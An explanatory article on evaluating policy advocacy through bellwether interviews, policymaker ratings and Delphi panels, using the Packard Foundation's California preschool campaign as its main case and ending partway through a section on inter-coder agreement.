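# Bellwether interviews and structured expert panels in advocacy evaluation

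## What an evaluator of advocacy needs to find out

Advocacy evaluation assesses whether efforts to change public policy are making progress, and what those efforts contributed. The Global Family Research Project's *From the Director's Desk* defines advocacy to include the strategies, actions and proposals people use to try to inform or influence government decisions, from one-to-one meetings to testimony at hearings. Charitable foundations in the United States have put a growing share of their grants into advocacy. They and the organisations they fund want to know whether it is making progress, usually well before a legislature votes.

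Evaluators cannot answer that question early from votes and laws, so they turn to people well placed to notice change. There are four established ways of asking them. Bellwether interviews are structured conversations with influential, politically informed people whose jobs require them to follow many policy issues. In policymaker ratings, advocates or other informed people score individual policymakers on their support for an issue and their influence over it. In an intense-period debrief, an evaluator interviews advocates soon after a burst of policy activity. In a Delphi panel, experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds.

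### Why advocacy is hard to evaluate

Someone evaluating a job-training class can count how many of its graduates found work. Advocacy is harder to evaluate, partly because its results can take years to appear. Guthrie, Louie and colleagues (2005), in *The Challenge of Assessing Policy and Advocacy Activities*, note that foundations typically fund work for one to three years at a time, while a change in policy can take much longer. Berry, Baumgartner and colleagues (2007), in *Washington*, describe a proposal for federal funding to screen infants' hearing that circulated in Congress for a decade before legislators included it in an omnibus bill. Its supporters made the same basic argument throughout. The researchers also followed 98 issues that Washington lobbyists were working on, and found some change of policy on 30 percent of them within about two years and on 40 percent within about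 four. An evaluator who asked only whether policy had changed would have had nothing to report on the other 60 percent, even after four years.

When policy does change, many people can claim credit. Teles and Schmitt, in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, compare two American campaigns that looked similar. Advocates of health care reform spent decades and hundreds of millions of dollars, and they got a law in 2010. Advocates of a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions worked for more than a decade, with the support of united environmental groups and large businesses, but their bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt think the difference may have been mainly luck. If they are even partly right, the outcome of a campaign is a poor guide to the quality of its advocacy.

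Evaluators also cannot observe much of what advocates do. Buffardi, Hearn and Tilley (2017) observe in *Refining advocacy assessment* that the core of the work is conversation, often between only two people, in private and with no record. Either person may have reasons to exaggerate or understate the conversation's importance, so the evaluator does not know the direction of the bias. Because the same few people tend to work on an issue for years, there may be very few independent witnesses.

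Guthrie and colleagues therefore suggest that evaluators of a short grant ask how the work improved the environment for a policy, instead of whether the policy passed. Evaluators can look at how much attention decision makers give the issue and the terms in which they discuss it. Teles and Schmitt are sceptical of such interim goals. They argue that an issue can lie dormant for decades and then move abruptly, and that an early success may only mobilise the opposition. They see evaluation as a craft of trained judgement and think no single metric will capture influence. This is a good objection to treating a rise in attention as progress towards a law, but it has less force against measuring attention, because an evaluator with excellent judgement would still want to know whether it has risen.

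### Salience and framing

The policy agenda is the short list of issues that decision makers are giving serious attention at a given time. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) points out that governments face far more problems than they have the attention and resources to take up, which is why the list is short. Salience is how much attention and priority a defined group gives an issue, relative to other issues. An issue may be salient to health reporters but not to the legislators who write the budget, so a claim about salience has to name the group. It also has to compare the issue with others. If legislators talk more about everything in an election year, an issue they discuss more only at the same rate as the rest has not become more salient.

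Framing is the choice of which aspects of an issue to stress when saying what the problem is, who is responsible and what should be done. Robert Entman's definition, which *Concept Navigation and Classification via Open-Source Large Language Model Processing* (2025) applies to parliamentary speeches on artificial intelligence, adds moral evaluation to that list. It also describes framing as making some aspects of a reality "more salient" in a text, meaning more prominent within a discussion of the issue. This can be confused with the salience an evaluator measures, which is the prominence of the whole issue relative to competing issues.

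An evaluator can separate salience from framing by using a different denominator for each. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) analysed 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and April 2026. Speeches touching on AI rose from 1.06 to 1.70 percent of all speeches, which is a measure of salience. Among the speeches on AI, the share that connected it with work rose from 18.0 to 33.8 percent. This is a rough measure of framing, because it records which aspect speakers raised but not what they said about it. Multiplying the two shares shows that speeches on AI and work rose threefold, from about 0.19 to about 0.57 percent of all speeches. Greater attention to AI contributed a factor of 1.6 and the turn towards work a factor of 1.9, which an evaluator could not have found by counting only the speeches on AI and work.

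The same speeches show that groups can give an issue similar attention but frame it in opposite ways. Party families differed little in how much they talked about AI and work. Among speeches with a clear diagnosis, roughly nine in ten from the radical left presented AI as a threat to workers, while 80 to 86 percent of those from liberal, conservative, Christian-democratic and radical-right parties presented it as an opportunity.

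Salience and framing can also change independently over time. When gasoline prices soared in 2006, tax breaks for American oil companies became more salient in Congress, but their framing stayed the same. According to Berry and colleagues, liberal members, who had fought the breaks for years, took the opportunity to repeat their familiar arguments, with modest legislative success.

The federal excise tax on telephone bills went the other way. It dated from the Spanish-American War, when only the upper class had telephones, and phone companies were pressing Congress to abolish it. Then the economy weakened, and legislators came to see the tax as 5 billion dollars a year that they were reluctant to give up. This new perspective dominated what little discussion there was. The framing had changed completely on an issue that hardly anyone was talking about. (Berry and colleagues were coding frames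 and not attention, so the salience half of both stories rests on their description.)

Greussing and Boomgaarden (2017), in *Shifting the refugee narrative?*, analysed 10,606 articles on refugees and asylum in six Austrian newspapers from January 2015 to January 2016. Coverage surged, but established narratives about security and economic burden remained among the most prominent. The range of frames widened as attention rose and then narrowed again, so an evaluator who measured it only while it was wide might have reported a lasting change. Salience and framing can also change together. *An Evolutionary Factor Analysis Approach*, a study of media discussion of the death penalty in the United States, traces a steep rise in attention and a new definition of the issue to the same period, beginning in the late 1990s.

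Reframing seems to be rare, at least over the life of a typical grant. Of the 98 issues that Berry and colleagues followed, four had acquired a new frame 18 to 24 months later. Three of those were partial changes, in which a new argument joined the old ones, and the fourth was the telephone tax. This low rate is a reason for caution before reporting that a two-year campaign changed the terms of debate. However, most of the 98 issues were already well along in the legislative process, so the study could not show how a new issue gets its first frame. Two years is also too short to catch slow change, such as the gradual rise of wrongful convictions as an argument about capital punishment.

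### Support and political will

Support means being in favour of a proposal, and a proposal can have wide support without anyone acting on it. In *Political Will*, the pollster Charney (2009) gives the examples of preschool education and measures against drunk driving. Both had very broad public support, but neither had much influence on the decisions of voters or leaders, because neither had become a point of conflict. People may also pay close attention to a bill without supporting it, and its opponents may follow it more closely than its supporters do.

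Charney defines political will as opinion plus intensity plus salience, meaning that a person has a view, holds it strongly, and lets it affect their choices. He was writing mainly about voters and proposed measuring all three factors with polls. Stachowiak, Afflerback and Howlett's *Measuring Political Will* applies the same factors to elected decision makers, which is the version an advocacy evaluator usually needs. On Charney's account, a popular opinion without intensity or without salience produces no political will, so the factors combine more like a product than the sum his definition suggests.

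He illustrates this with a story about an unnamed country where a rich donor funded a campaign for foreign aid in an election year. People told pollsters that aid was good, candidates agreed, and the consultants congratulated themselves. But nobody could find a voter who had based their vote on the issue, and the second-highest official elected said the promise to increase aid was the first one to break.

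*Defining Political Will* (Post, Raile and Raile, 2010) defines political will more demandingly, as "the extent of committed support among key decision makers" for a particular solution to a particular problem. The fuller version requires enough committed decision makers to carry the policy through. They must share an understanding of the problem and see the solution as potentially effective, and the problem must already be on the formal agenda. This definition therefore makes salience and framing part of political will. *A Theory of “Political Will” for Reforms* (Karpuska and Khemani, 2026) instead models it as politicians' intrinsic motivation and career concerns. If a handful of legislators came to care intensely about a bill, political will would rise on Charney's formula, but it would still be insufficient under Post and colleagues' definition if they were too few to pass it.

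### Three claims that need different evidence

Suppose legislators are talking about an issue more than they did two years ago. To call this a success, the foundation that paid for the advocacy needs to show that a shift occurred, that the advocates' messages are present in it, and that the advocates caused it.

To show that an issue's standing has shifted, an evaluator needs to put the same questions to comparable people at least twice. Each complete round of interviews or ratings is called a wave. A single wave shows where an issue stands at the time, and asking respondents to recall where it stood two years earlier is a weak substitute for having asked them then. The evaluator needs answers that show where the issue stands relative to others if the claim is about salience, and respondents' own words about the issue if it is about framing.

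For the message claim, the evaluator needs a dated record of what the advocates were saying, to compare with what respondents say before the interviewer has supplied any wording. Coffman and Reed's *Unique Methods in Advocacy Evaluation* recommends this kind of content analysis for bellwether interviews. It can be hard to tell whose message respondents are repeating, because coalition partners share their language and an argument may have been in circulation long before the campaign began, as the arguments against oil tax breaks were. A figure or phrase that only the advocates had used is far better evidence than a shared general sentiment.

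The causal claim is that without the advocates the shift would not have happened, or would have been smaller or later. Nobody observed what would have happened without them, and Guthrie and colleagues say flatly that advocacy offers no control group. Buffardi and colleagues suggest partial remedies: a timeline that starts years before the campaign, a comparison of the advocates' explanation with rival explanations, and structured comparisons between places where a factor was present and places where it was absent. An evaluator can also track a comparison issue, one the advocates did not work on, in the same way as their own, to see what changed without their work. Buffardi and colleagues found comparisons across issues limited because issues differ in character and in the actors involved. They learned more by comparing regions or government agencies within one campaign. A comparison issue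 may therefore reveal a general trend, but it is a poor substitute for a control group.

Evaluators can easily slide from one claim to the next, and the guidance does not always help. Coffman and Reed advise that at least half of the bellwethers should have no special connection to the issue, so that evaluators can more plausibly attribute any awareness they find to advocacy rather than personal experience. This makes personal experience a less likely explanation, but a scandal, a price spike or somebody else's campaign could have reached the same people. Coffman and Reed also write that the interviews can indicate whether advocates have succeeded in moving their issue onto the agenda. That is a causal claim, and the interviews they describe mostly provide evidence for the other two kinds of claim.

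The congressional examples show that attention or framing can shift without advocates having caused it. On oil tax breaks, attention shifted and the liberals' arguments appeared in the debate, but the price of gasoline had opened it. On the telephone tax, the framing shifted because of the economy, and the phone companies' message was not the one that spread. Advocates may also cause a shift without leaving any trace of their wording. Buffardi and colleagues mention an institution that worked mainly behind the scenes and was widely regarded as one of the main contributors to substantial changes. A media search for the campaign's name would have underestimated the institution's part.

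### Choosing among the four methods

Bellwether interviews, policymaker ratings and intense-period debriefs came out of foundation-funded evaluations in the United States in the 2000s, including work on universal preschool in California and on federal immigration reform. Evaluators borrowed the Delphi panel, which is older. The choice between these methods depends largely on who answers the questions. Bellwethers outside the issue can show what has reached people with no stake in it. Advocates know first-hand what happened but, as Teles and Schmitt warn, have every incentive to overstate their own importance.

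| Method | Who answers | What comes back | Which claims it can bear on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bellwether interviews | Influential people who follow many issues, at least half of them unconnected to the issue in question | The issues they name as top priorities, their own account of the issue, and forecasts | Shift in salience or framing, if there are two or more waves; presence of the advocates' messages. On cause, only the respondents' opinion |
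| Policymaker ratings | Advocates or other informed people, who score each policymaker | Numbers for support and influence, with the raters' confidence in them | Shift in support, if there are two or more waves. Little on framing or messages, and nothing direct on cause |
| Intense-period debriefs | Advocates, soon after the events | An account of what happened, who decided what, and why | Cause, as a sequence of events to check against other sources; also a record of the messages advocates used |
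| Delphi panel | Experts, anonymously and over several rounds | The spread of the group's judgements, with reasons and remaining disagreements | Expert opinion on whether a shift occurred and on how plausible the rival causes are. Presence of messages only if the panel examines actual statements |

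## Choosing and interviewing bellwethers

The David and Lucile Packard Foundation, which made grants for universal preschool in California, wanted to know whether its grantees were getting the issue onto the state's policy agenda. The Harvard Family Research Project, an evaluation group then attached to Harvard's school of education, devised the bellwether interview to find out. Coffman and Reed divide it into five steps: choose the categories of people to interview, draw the sample, set up the interviews, conduct them, and analyse the answers. Only the second and third differ from an ordinary interview with well-informed people. The evaluator draws a sample in which at least half the people have no special connection to the issue, and sets up the interviews without letting anyone know beforehand what issue they are about.

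### Whom to interview

Coffman and Reed suggest categories that include policymakers, journalists, funders, researchers, business people, trade associations and advocates. The evaluator picks those whose opinions carry weight on the issue. Elizabeth Blair's 2007 article for the Harvard Family Research Project describes six groups in California: policymakers, advocates, academics and think-tank staff, journalists, business representatives and funders. The first wave had 40 respondents, so the groups averaged fewer than seven members, which is enough to illustrate a group's views but too few to support a finding about that group.

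The evaluator then sets criteria for individuals, such as party, region, gender and ethnicity, and asks experts on the subject to nominate people who fit them.

The rule about unconnected people matters because their mentions of an issue are better evidence that it has spread beyond the people who work on it. A preschool researcher who names preschool as one of the state's top three issues would probably have done so in any year. If a business lobbyist who spends her days on taxes and water names it, the issue has reached someone with no professional reason to look for it, and she has ranked it above issues she knows better. People who work on the issue are still worth interviewing because they know more about the obstacles, but the evaluator should report their answers separately.

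Coffman and Reed do not define a "special connection" to an issue. The California evaluators interviewed leaders whom the Packard Foundation did not fund. That test is easier to pass than having no special connection to preschool, because someone can work on preschool for a whole career without a Packard grant, and advocates were one of the six groups interviewed. Before anyone nominates respondents, an evaluator could set a stricter rule, for example counting people as unconnected only if they have no job duties on the issue and have taken no public position on it in the past three years.

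### What to put in the invitation

The invitation gives the general subject of the interview but not the specific issue, so that answers reflect what was already on the respondent's mind. A legislator who knew the call was about preschool might name it out of politeness, or ask an aide for a briefing and repeat it. The evaluator would then record an awareness that the legislator did not have before the invitation.

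Withholding the topic also affects who takes part, because people who find preschool dull or politically dangerous cannot turn down the interview for that reason.

Evaluators have differed in how much they tell interviewees about the topic beforehand. Cook, of the Seattle firm Organizational Research Services (ORS), describes telling them only that the conversation will cover a range of policy issues. The California respondents knew that theirs would concern education policy for children. A vaguer invitation makes the answers less influenced by advance knowledge of the topic, but a legislator's scheduler, who wants to know what the meeting is for, is probably less likely to accept it.

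### From the open question to the specific ones

Coffman and Reed give six sample questions. With one more from Blair's article, which appears second here, they run as follows.

| Question, in brief | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Which three issues are at the top of the state's policy agenda? | Salience, through unprompted mentions, and which issues are competing for attention |
| Which three are at the top for the state's children? | The issue's standing within its own field. This is weaker evidence, because the interviewer has now supplied the field |
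| How familiar are you with the policy? (The interviewer then probes what the respondent knows.) | Awareness, framing and any trace of the advocates' messages |
| Who are its main advocates and opponents? | How visible each side is, which is not the same as how influential |
| Considering the present context, should the state adopt it now or soon? | The respondent's own support |
| How likely is adoption in the next five years? | A forecast |
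| If the state adopts it, what should it worry about in carrying it out? | Practical objections, often from people who favour the policy |

Interview questions run from open to specific so that respondents can raise the issue before the interviewer does. Once the interviewer has said "universal preschool," a respondent's later mention of it cannot count as unprompted. The interviewer's label for the policy can also affect how respondents frame the problem. "Universal preschool" and "help for working parents" invite different accounts of it, so an evaluator who wants the respondent's own account should use the plainest label that identifies the policy.

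The question about whether the state should adopt the policy is ambiguously worded. Because it asks respondents to consider the educational, social and political context, a "no" could mean that the policy is a bad idea or that this is the wrong year to adopt it. The interviewer needs to ask which the respondent means. The forecast that follows is separate, since a budget official may want the policy but believe it has no chance of being adopted.

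Blair lists the question about advocates and opponents after those on support and likelihood, while Coffman and Reed list it before them. Neither source gives a reason. One reason to prefer Blair's order is that a respondent who has just named a disliked union as the main advocate might judge the union instead of the policy. The order should stay the same in every wave, because otherwise a change in the answers may only reflect a change in the questionnaire.

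In the last step, the evaluator codes the answers to judge how far the issue and the advocates' messages have got. The evaluator also uses them to tell advocates what this audience does not know and how it is receiving their arguments, while they can still change course.

### Preschool in California

In 2003 the Packard Foundation began a ten-year grant programme whose goal was voluntary, good-quality preschool for all of California's three- and four-year-olds by 2013. The evaluation started the next year. Gale Berkowitz, who directed evaluation at the foundation, recalled in GOOD's *more on evaluation for learning* that there were almost no established methods for evaluating advocacy. The foundation wanted a continuous flow of information it could act on, which it thought would be more useful than a single report at the end. According to the Harvard Family Research Project, the evaluators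 also used media tracking, policy tracking, policymaker ratings and reports from grantees.

They interviewed 40 bellwethers in 2005. In June 2006 Californians voted on Proposition 82, a ballot measure to fund preschool for four-year-olds. The research centre PACE (Policy Analysis for California Education) estimated that the measure would cost at least $23 billion over ten years. It would have enrolled about 70 percent of four-year-olds in free half-day preschool, when about 64 percent already attended some kind of preschool centre. An additional 1.7 percent income tax on individuals making at least $400,000 and couples making more than $800,000 would have paid for it. Education Week (2006) reported that more than 60 percent of voters rejected the measure.

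The evaluators repeated the interviews in 2008 with more than 70 people, including 30 new local respondents. In *Preschool for California's Children*, Coffman, Weiss and colleagues (2009) reviewed the programme's first five years and concluded that a strong community of advocates had firmly established preschool on the state's policy agenda. State and local policymakers now supported expanding good preschool, whereas their support had previously been only nominal. This conclusion came from the evaluation as a whole, so it does not measure how the bellwethers' answers had changed.

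Comparing the two waves would be difficult in any case, because the sample's make-up changed. In an invented example, a quarter of the 40 state-level respondents named preschool in both 2005 and 2008, and half of the 30 local respondents added in 2008 named it too. The total would rise from 10 of 40 to 25 of 70, or from 25 to 36 percent, even though the state-level share stayed the same. Evaluators can avoid this problem by comparing only the state-level respondents across the two waves and treating the local ones as a first wave of their own.

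The second weakness is priming. Respondents knew beforehand that the interview concerned children's education. The opening question asked them to think about "policy issues in general—not just issues related to children". This sensibly tried to broaden the topic, but it also mentioned children just before they answered. Some of them probably named education or preschool more readily than they would have in a conversation about California politics at large, so the measured salience is likely to be too high in both waves.

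Subtracting the first wave's results from the second's cancels the bias only if the hint worked equally well in both waves. After a statewide vote on preschool, the words "children's education" may well have brought preschool to mind faster in 2008 than in 2005.

That vote is also the main obstacle to crediting the foundation's grantees with any rise, because everyone in California politics had just lived through a campaign about preschool. Early in 2006, a state commission responsible for programmes under a 1998 ballot measure had launched pro-preschool advertising. Education Week reported that Republican legislators and low-tax advocates questioned whether Rob Reiner, the Democratic activist behind Proposition 82, was using the advertisements to sway voters, though Reiner maintained that he had no part in developing them. The idea was also already familiar to insiders. Jacobson (2009) writes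 in *On the Cusp in California* that policymakers and advocates had proposed universal preschool repeatedly over two decades.

### What happened to the policy

Jacobson's report came out seven months after the evaluators' summary and is much gloomier. California was behind the national average in the share of children enrolled in state preschool or Head Start, the federal programme for poor families, and the state's budget was in trouble. The two accounts are compatible, because a state can pay attention to preschool without providing much of it. California had also made a modest reform in 2008, when it merged most of its overlapping preschool schemes into one.

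The Packard Foundation's *Children, Families, and Communities Program* (2024) describes what followed. In 2010 Governor Schwarzenegger signed a law creating transitional kindergarten, a new public-school grade for four-year-olds with autumn birthdays. Advocates later defeated cuts Governor Brown proposed. Governor Newsom took office in 2019 and made preschool a top priority, and in 2021 he signed a bill phasing in transitional kindergarten for all four-year-olds over four years. The foundation expected the programme to serve up to 400,000 children by 2026. The Learning Policy Institute's *Universal Preschool in California* puts the investment at $4 billion and reports that the state's commitment covers three-year-olds only if their families' incomes are low enough.

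The foundation's timeline gives the 2003 goal as preschool for all four-year-olds, but the original target also included three-year-olds. This omission makes the outcome look closer to the original aim than it was. The law for four-year-olds came eight years after the target date.

This history supports the evaluators' view that preschool had a lasting place on the agenda, since a governor signed a preschool law within two years of their summary. But it gives no reason to think that a policy on the agenda will be adopted soon. The sample question about likelihood covers the next five years. For respondents in 2005, that period ended in 2010, when the state created a grade for some four-year-olds. For those in 2008, it ended in 2013, eight years before universal preschool became law. A respondent who called universal preschool unlikely both times would have been right both times. The 2006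 defeat shows another limit of the method in states with ballot measures, since voters can reject a proposal that bellwethers, who are insiders, take seriously. However, many of those who voted against the 2006 measure may have been rejecting the tax.

The question about implementation also looks worth asking in hindsight. In 2006 PACE raised the concern that community preschools might not survive if nearby public schools offered free places. The Learning Policy Institute reports that fewer four-year-olds are enrolling in community programmes as transitional kindergarten has expanded.

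The Packard Foundation judged its own programme a success. The achievements it listed included influential champions for preschool and a research-based case for it (Packard Foundation, 2014). This is not independent confirmation, because the foundation drew the list from its own documents, its staff, the evaluation reports and the lead evaluator.

Parker's *Evaluation of the David and Lucile Packard Foundation's Preschool for California's Children* describes how the evaluators changed course over nine years when methods did not work or the foundation's strategy shifted. One difficulty was learning anything that the foundation's programme officers did not already know. Interviewing bellwethers outside the field is a reasonable way to address this, since programme officers spend most of their time with people inside it.

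### Other uses, and interviews that announce their topic

ORS has used the method in two other ways. In one project, its evaluators interviewed bellwethers before and after a campaign that promoted library funding to the public and, through the public, to local decision makers. In the other, they interviewed bellwethers at the start of an education reform effort to learn what progress was realistic and which messages might work. Cook suggests that interviews after a campaign can help show its contribution to political will. But a change in the local budget could also have moved libraries up the agenda.

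Published evaluations with full numbers more often come from interviews whose respondents knew the topic. The Lewin Group, a consultancy, conducted almost 70 telephone interviews about the Center for Tobacco-Free Kids, an American advocacy organisation. According to the Harvard Family Research Project (2007), the evaluators chose leaders connected to tobacco control and told them that the interview was about the Center's work. This let them ask how each person had dealt with the Center and what it should do better. A bellwether interviewer can hardly ask these questions, because the respondent may never have heard of the organisation. However, the evaluators could not learn whether people outside tobacco control were thinking about tobacco. The Lewin Group's approach therefore suits evaluators who need a verdict on an organisation, while bellwether interviews suit those who need to know an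 issue's standing.

Opinion leader research is a related method. *The Role of the Opinion Leader Research Process in Informing Policy Making* describes work by the nutrition programme Alive & Thrive and UNICEF in Cambodia, Laos, Thailand, Indonesia and Timor-Leste in 2015 and 2016. The researchers reviewed existing policies and held in-depth interviews to learn what motivated people to support breastfeeding and how advocates could reach opinion leaders. This resembles the formative half of a bellwether study. Its purpose was to plan advocacy, not to measure whether advocacy had worked.

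### What goes wrong in the field

Nominators pick people they know, which is awkward for Coffman and Reed's procedure because experts on an issue must find people who have nothing to do with it. At ORS, the clients helped draw up the list, so the organisations being evaluated had a say in who would judge their progress.

Studies outside the bellwether tradition have the same problem more severely. *Restricting Sales of Menthol Tobacco Products*, a study of three Minnesota cities, used 50 interviews with people whom the funders and advocacy agencies had identified, and leaders of the funding agencies helped write the questions. This approach may be acceptable for learning how a campaign proceeded, but it would not work for finding out what a city's politicians in general thought of the campaign.

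A good way to limit nominators' influence over who is interviewed is to list positions before names. The evaluator lists, for example, the chair of the appropriations committee and the head of the largest newspaper's capitol bureau, then approaches whoever holds those posts. Nominators only fill gaps, and at least one of them should be an opponent of the policy. The Lewin Group relied on expert suggestions but deliberately included the Center's critics. A list of positions also helps with later waves of interviews, when elections have replaced many of the people who held them.

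Refusals are a more serious problem than the overall rate suggests because some groups refuse more often than others. *Identifying Trustworthy Experts* invited 40 people involved in Australian health policy and interviewed 32, an excellent rate. But 18 of the 20 civil servants agreed, compared with only 4 of the 8 ministers, former ministers and former premiers. *A pilot qualitative study of New Zealand policymakers' knowledge of, and attitudes to, the tobacco industry* also found officials much easier to recruit than politicians. It suggests that aides guard politicians' time and may block interviews on controversial subjects, and that politicians worry about the consequences of speaking even when the interview is anonymous.

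Bellwether studies depend on interviewing politicians. If an evaluator replaces each one who refuses with a willing official, the findings will come to reflect the civil service's agenda. ORS had to rely partly on whoever was available, because bellwethers had little time and some had left office. The evaluator should replace each person who declines with someone from the same category, and publish the number invited and interviewed in each category for every wave. Starting with a long list also helps. For *Public, private and personal*, a New Zealand study of smoke-free policy, researchers approached 107 people, including 48 current and past members of parliament: 20 from the National Party, 14 from Labour and 14 from other parties.

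The name of the interviewer's employer can reveal the topic. A respondent who hears that the caller is from the Harvard Family Research Project can guess a good deal before the first question, and the name of a foundation known for its preschool grants would reveal more. A name like Organizational Research Services reveals less. An evaluator with a revealing name can hire a general research firm to make the calls, and should check what a respondent would find by searching for the interviewer online.

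Respondents also talk to each other. Forty prominent people in one state capital share offices, committees and lunches, so those interviewed early can tell others the topic. Keeping the fieldwork short and booking colleagues on the same day both help. The interviewer can also end by asking whether the respondent had known or guessed the topic beforehand. If many had, the evaluator can set aside their opening answers or check whether preschool came up more often in later interviews than in early ones.

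### Withholding the topic

Researchers normally tell politicians and officials what an interview is about. In the New Zealand smoke-free study, interviewees first received an information sheet and signed a consent form, and the researchers repeatedly stressed their anonymity. A bellwether interviewer can do all of this, but the sheet will leave out a fact the respondent might want to know. This is usually called incomplete disclosure, and it differs from deception because everything the respondent hears is true.

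Interviewers usually address the ethical problem of withholding the topic by explaining the topic and their reason for withholding it at the end of the interview, then offering to let the respondent withdraw. The Belmont Report of 1979, which set out the principles behind American rules on research with human subjects, accepts incomplete disclosure only if it is truly necessary to the research, it hides no risk that is more than minimal, and there is an adequate plan for debriefing people where appropriate.

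The method easily meets the condition of necessity, but only for the opening questions, because the interviewer has named the policy by the third question in the table. There is little reason to wait until the end to explain. After the opening questions, the interviewer could tell the respondent that the rest of the conversation is about preschool and ask whether to go on. The unprompted answers would already be recorded, and the respondent could make an informed choice about continuing.

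The risk to a legislator is harder to judge because it is political and depends on the topic, which the interviewer has withheld. If she says that a popular policy has no chance, the remark could embarrass her if it reached the newspapers. Anonymity protects respondents only partly, because in a group of 40, a job title and a turn of phrase may be enough to identify one of them.

A bellwether might object more to how the evaluator uses her answers. In California the evaluators asked which messages and promotional activities had made the most lasting impression, and the foundation and its grantees used the findings to inform their strategy and messaging. A legislator who thought she was helping researchers understand state politics was also helping advocates lobby people like her. The explanation therefore needs to cover the topic, who paid for the interview and who will receive the findings.

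A right to withdraw afterwards is a poor substitute for a right to refuse beforehand, because the interviewer has already heard the answers and taking them back is awkward. This would be a strong objection if the respondents were patients or schoolchildren, but bellwethers are powerful people speaking about their work, and they regularly decline questions from journalists. On most issues the practice seems defensible if the invitation is honest. It is much less defensible where merely having discussed the topic could harm someone.

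If the invitation promises a range of policy issues, the evaluator has to cover a range in the interview to be honest with respondents. A useful way to do this is to ask the same questions about familiarity and likelihood for a comparison issue. If a respondent asks whether the interview is about preschool, the interviewer should not deny it. She can say that she would prefer to explain after the first few questions and offer to stop there, and she should record that the respondent had guessed.

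Withdrawals can also bias the results, since opponents of a policy may be the most likely to withdraw when they learn that its supporters paid for the interview. The evaluator should report how many people withdrew and from which categories.

The debrief causes the most difficulty in a study with several waves. Someone who learned in 2005 that the evaluators were interested in preschool cannot give them an unprompted answer in 2008, and may have told colleagues. Interviewing the same people again would otherwise be the best way to measure change, because it removes differences between samples. An evaluator who debriefs properly should instead interview new people in the same kinds of position and accept a noisier comparison. Postponing the full explanation until the last wave would allow the evaluator to keep the same respondents, but it would leave them uninformed for years about a study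 that was still using their answers.

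## Turning interview answers into measures of change

After two waves of bellwether interviews, an evaluator has to turn the transcripts into comparable numbers. This takes a codebook (written rules for sorting answers into categories) and at least two coders who apply it independently.

### Coding mentions and frames

Coders judge salience mainly by whether the respondent named the issue before the interviewer did. This can be unclear, since a legislator who lists "the budget, housing and education" may or may not have preschool in mind. Coders therefore also record how specific the mention was, perhaps on a scale from the broad field ("education") through the issue ("early childhood") to a particular policy ("free preschool for four-year-olds"). The evaluator decides in advance how specific an answer must be to count as a mention. If "education" is enough, the number of mentions will probably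 be high in any year and will hardly change when preschool advocates succeed.

Coders can record the issue's place in the list too, but Coffman and Reed's question doesn't ask respondents to rank their three issues. The first issue a respondent mentions may only be the first that came to mind, so an interviewer who wants a ranking has to ask for it. If someone lists five issues, coders should count only the first three. Otherwise, talkative respondents will raise every issue's score.

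*Computational frame analysis revisited* (Kunjar, Smith and colleagues, 2025), a study of American news coverage of the 2022 mpox epidemic, describes each frame by Entman's four elements: problem, cause, moral evaluation and remedy. Policy interviews can be coded the same way, but it helps to code the responsible party separately from the cause, since two people can agree that preschool costs too much and blame different people for it. Suppose a respondent says: "The deficit, housing, and free preschool. Half our kids start kindergarten behind because the good preschools cost more than rent. The legislature keeps ducking it, and it should just pay for a year for everyone."

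| Code | Entry for this answer |
|---|---|
| Named unprompted | Yes |
| Place in the list | Third of three |
| Level of detail | Particular policy |
| Problem | Children start school behind |
| Cause | Good preschools are too expensive |
| Responsible party | The legislature |
| Remedy | A state-funded year for every child |

Most answers will be less complete, so each element needs an entry for "none stated." Kunjar and colleagues told their coders to look for explicit statements and not to infer a frame from connotations. The same rule suits interviews, because a coder who knows the advocates' arguments can easily read them into a vague remark.

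The interviewer eventually asks everyone about the policy, so the evaluator can report the share of all respondents who use each frame. An evaluator who counted only those who named the issue unprompted would be comparing a few enthusiasts in the first wave with a larger and more ordinary group in the second.

### One codebook for both waves

The evaluator should finalize the codebook before the second wave of interviews. An evaluator who writes or loosens the coding rules after reading the new transcripts will tend to fit the rules to the new answers, and they will then match the older answers less well.

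In an invented study, 8 of 40 respondents name preschool in the first wave and 20 of 50 in the second, so the share rises from 20 to 40 percent. Two answers in the first wave and four in the second are arguable, and the coders counted half of each as mentions. The first wave could therefore have between 7 and 9 mentions, and the second between 18 and 22. Coders who are strict in both waves find a rise of 18.5 points, and coders who are lenient in both find 21.5. But if they are strict in the first wave and lenient in the second, the rise is 26.5 points, and the reverse gives 13.5. In this example, applying the same standard in both waves matters much more than how strict that standard is. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, recommend reporting bounds of this kind, which come from counting every ambiguous text first as a no and then as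 a yes.

Keeping the same codebook does not guarantee the same measurement, because coders also rely on things they never wrote down. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) describes a codebook for politicians' claims of credit after European summits. After several rounds of training, the original team reached an agreement score of 0.78, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Independent coders who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43. New coders hired for a second wave of interviews three years later are in much the same position as those independent coders.

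The best solution is to code the first wave twice. Coders first code it when it arrives, because advocates need early findings. After the second wave, one team codes all 90 transcripts in shuffled order, and the evaluator measures change only from that second coding. The second coding also lets the evaluator add a code for a frame that nobody had foreseen, as long as the coders apply it to both waves and the evaluator reports the addition.

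Coders should not know which wave a transcript comes from, since they probably know which result the client hopes for. Medical researchers have measured the effect of such knowledge by comparing trials in which the people judging outcomes knew who had received the treatment with trials in which they did not. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, a review of these comparisons, found that unblinded judging exaggerated the benefit on subjective yes-or-no outcomes, with odds ratios averaging 0.64 times those in blinded trials (95 percent interval 0.43 to 0.96). Studies that pooled objective with subjective outcomes showed almost no difference. A later review, *The impact of blinding on trial results*, rated the evidence from comparisons between different trials as low certainty. It gave a moderate rating to comparisons within a single trial, which also pointed to exaggeration.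 Deciding whether a vague answer counts as a mention is a subjective yes-or-no judgement, so interview coders are probably open to the same bias.

An assistant removes dates, names of office-holders and references to recent events from each transcript to hide its interview wave from the coders. Some clues will remain, so the evaluator can ask coders to guess the wave of each transcript and report how often they were right.

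### Agreement between coders

If two coders agree on 92 percent of transcripts, some of that agreement is luck. When most respondents do not name an issue, two coders who said "no" nearly every time would agree often without reading anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

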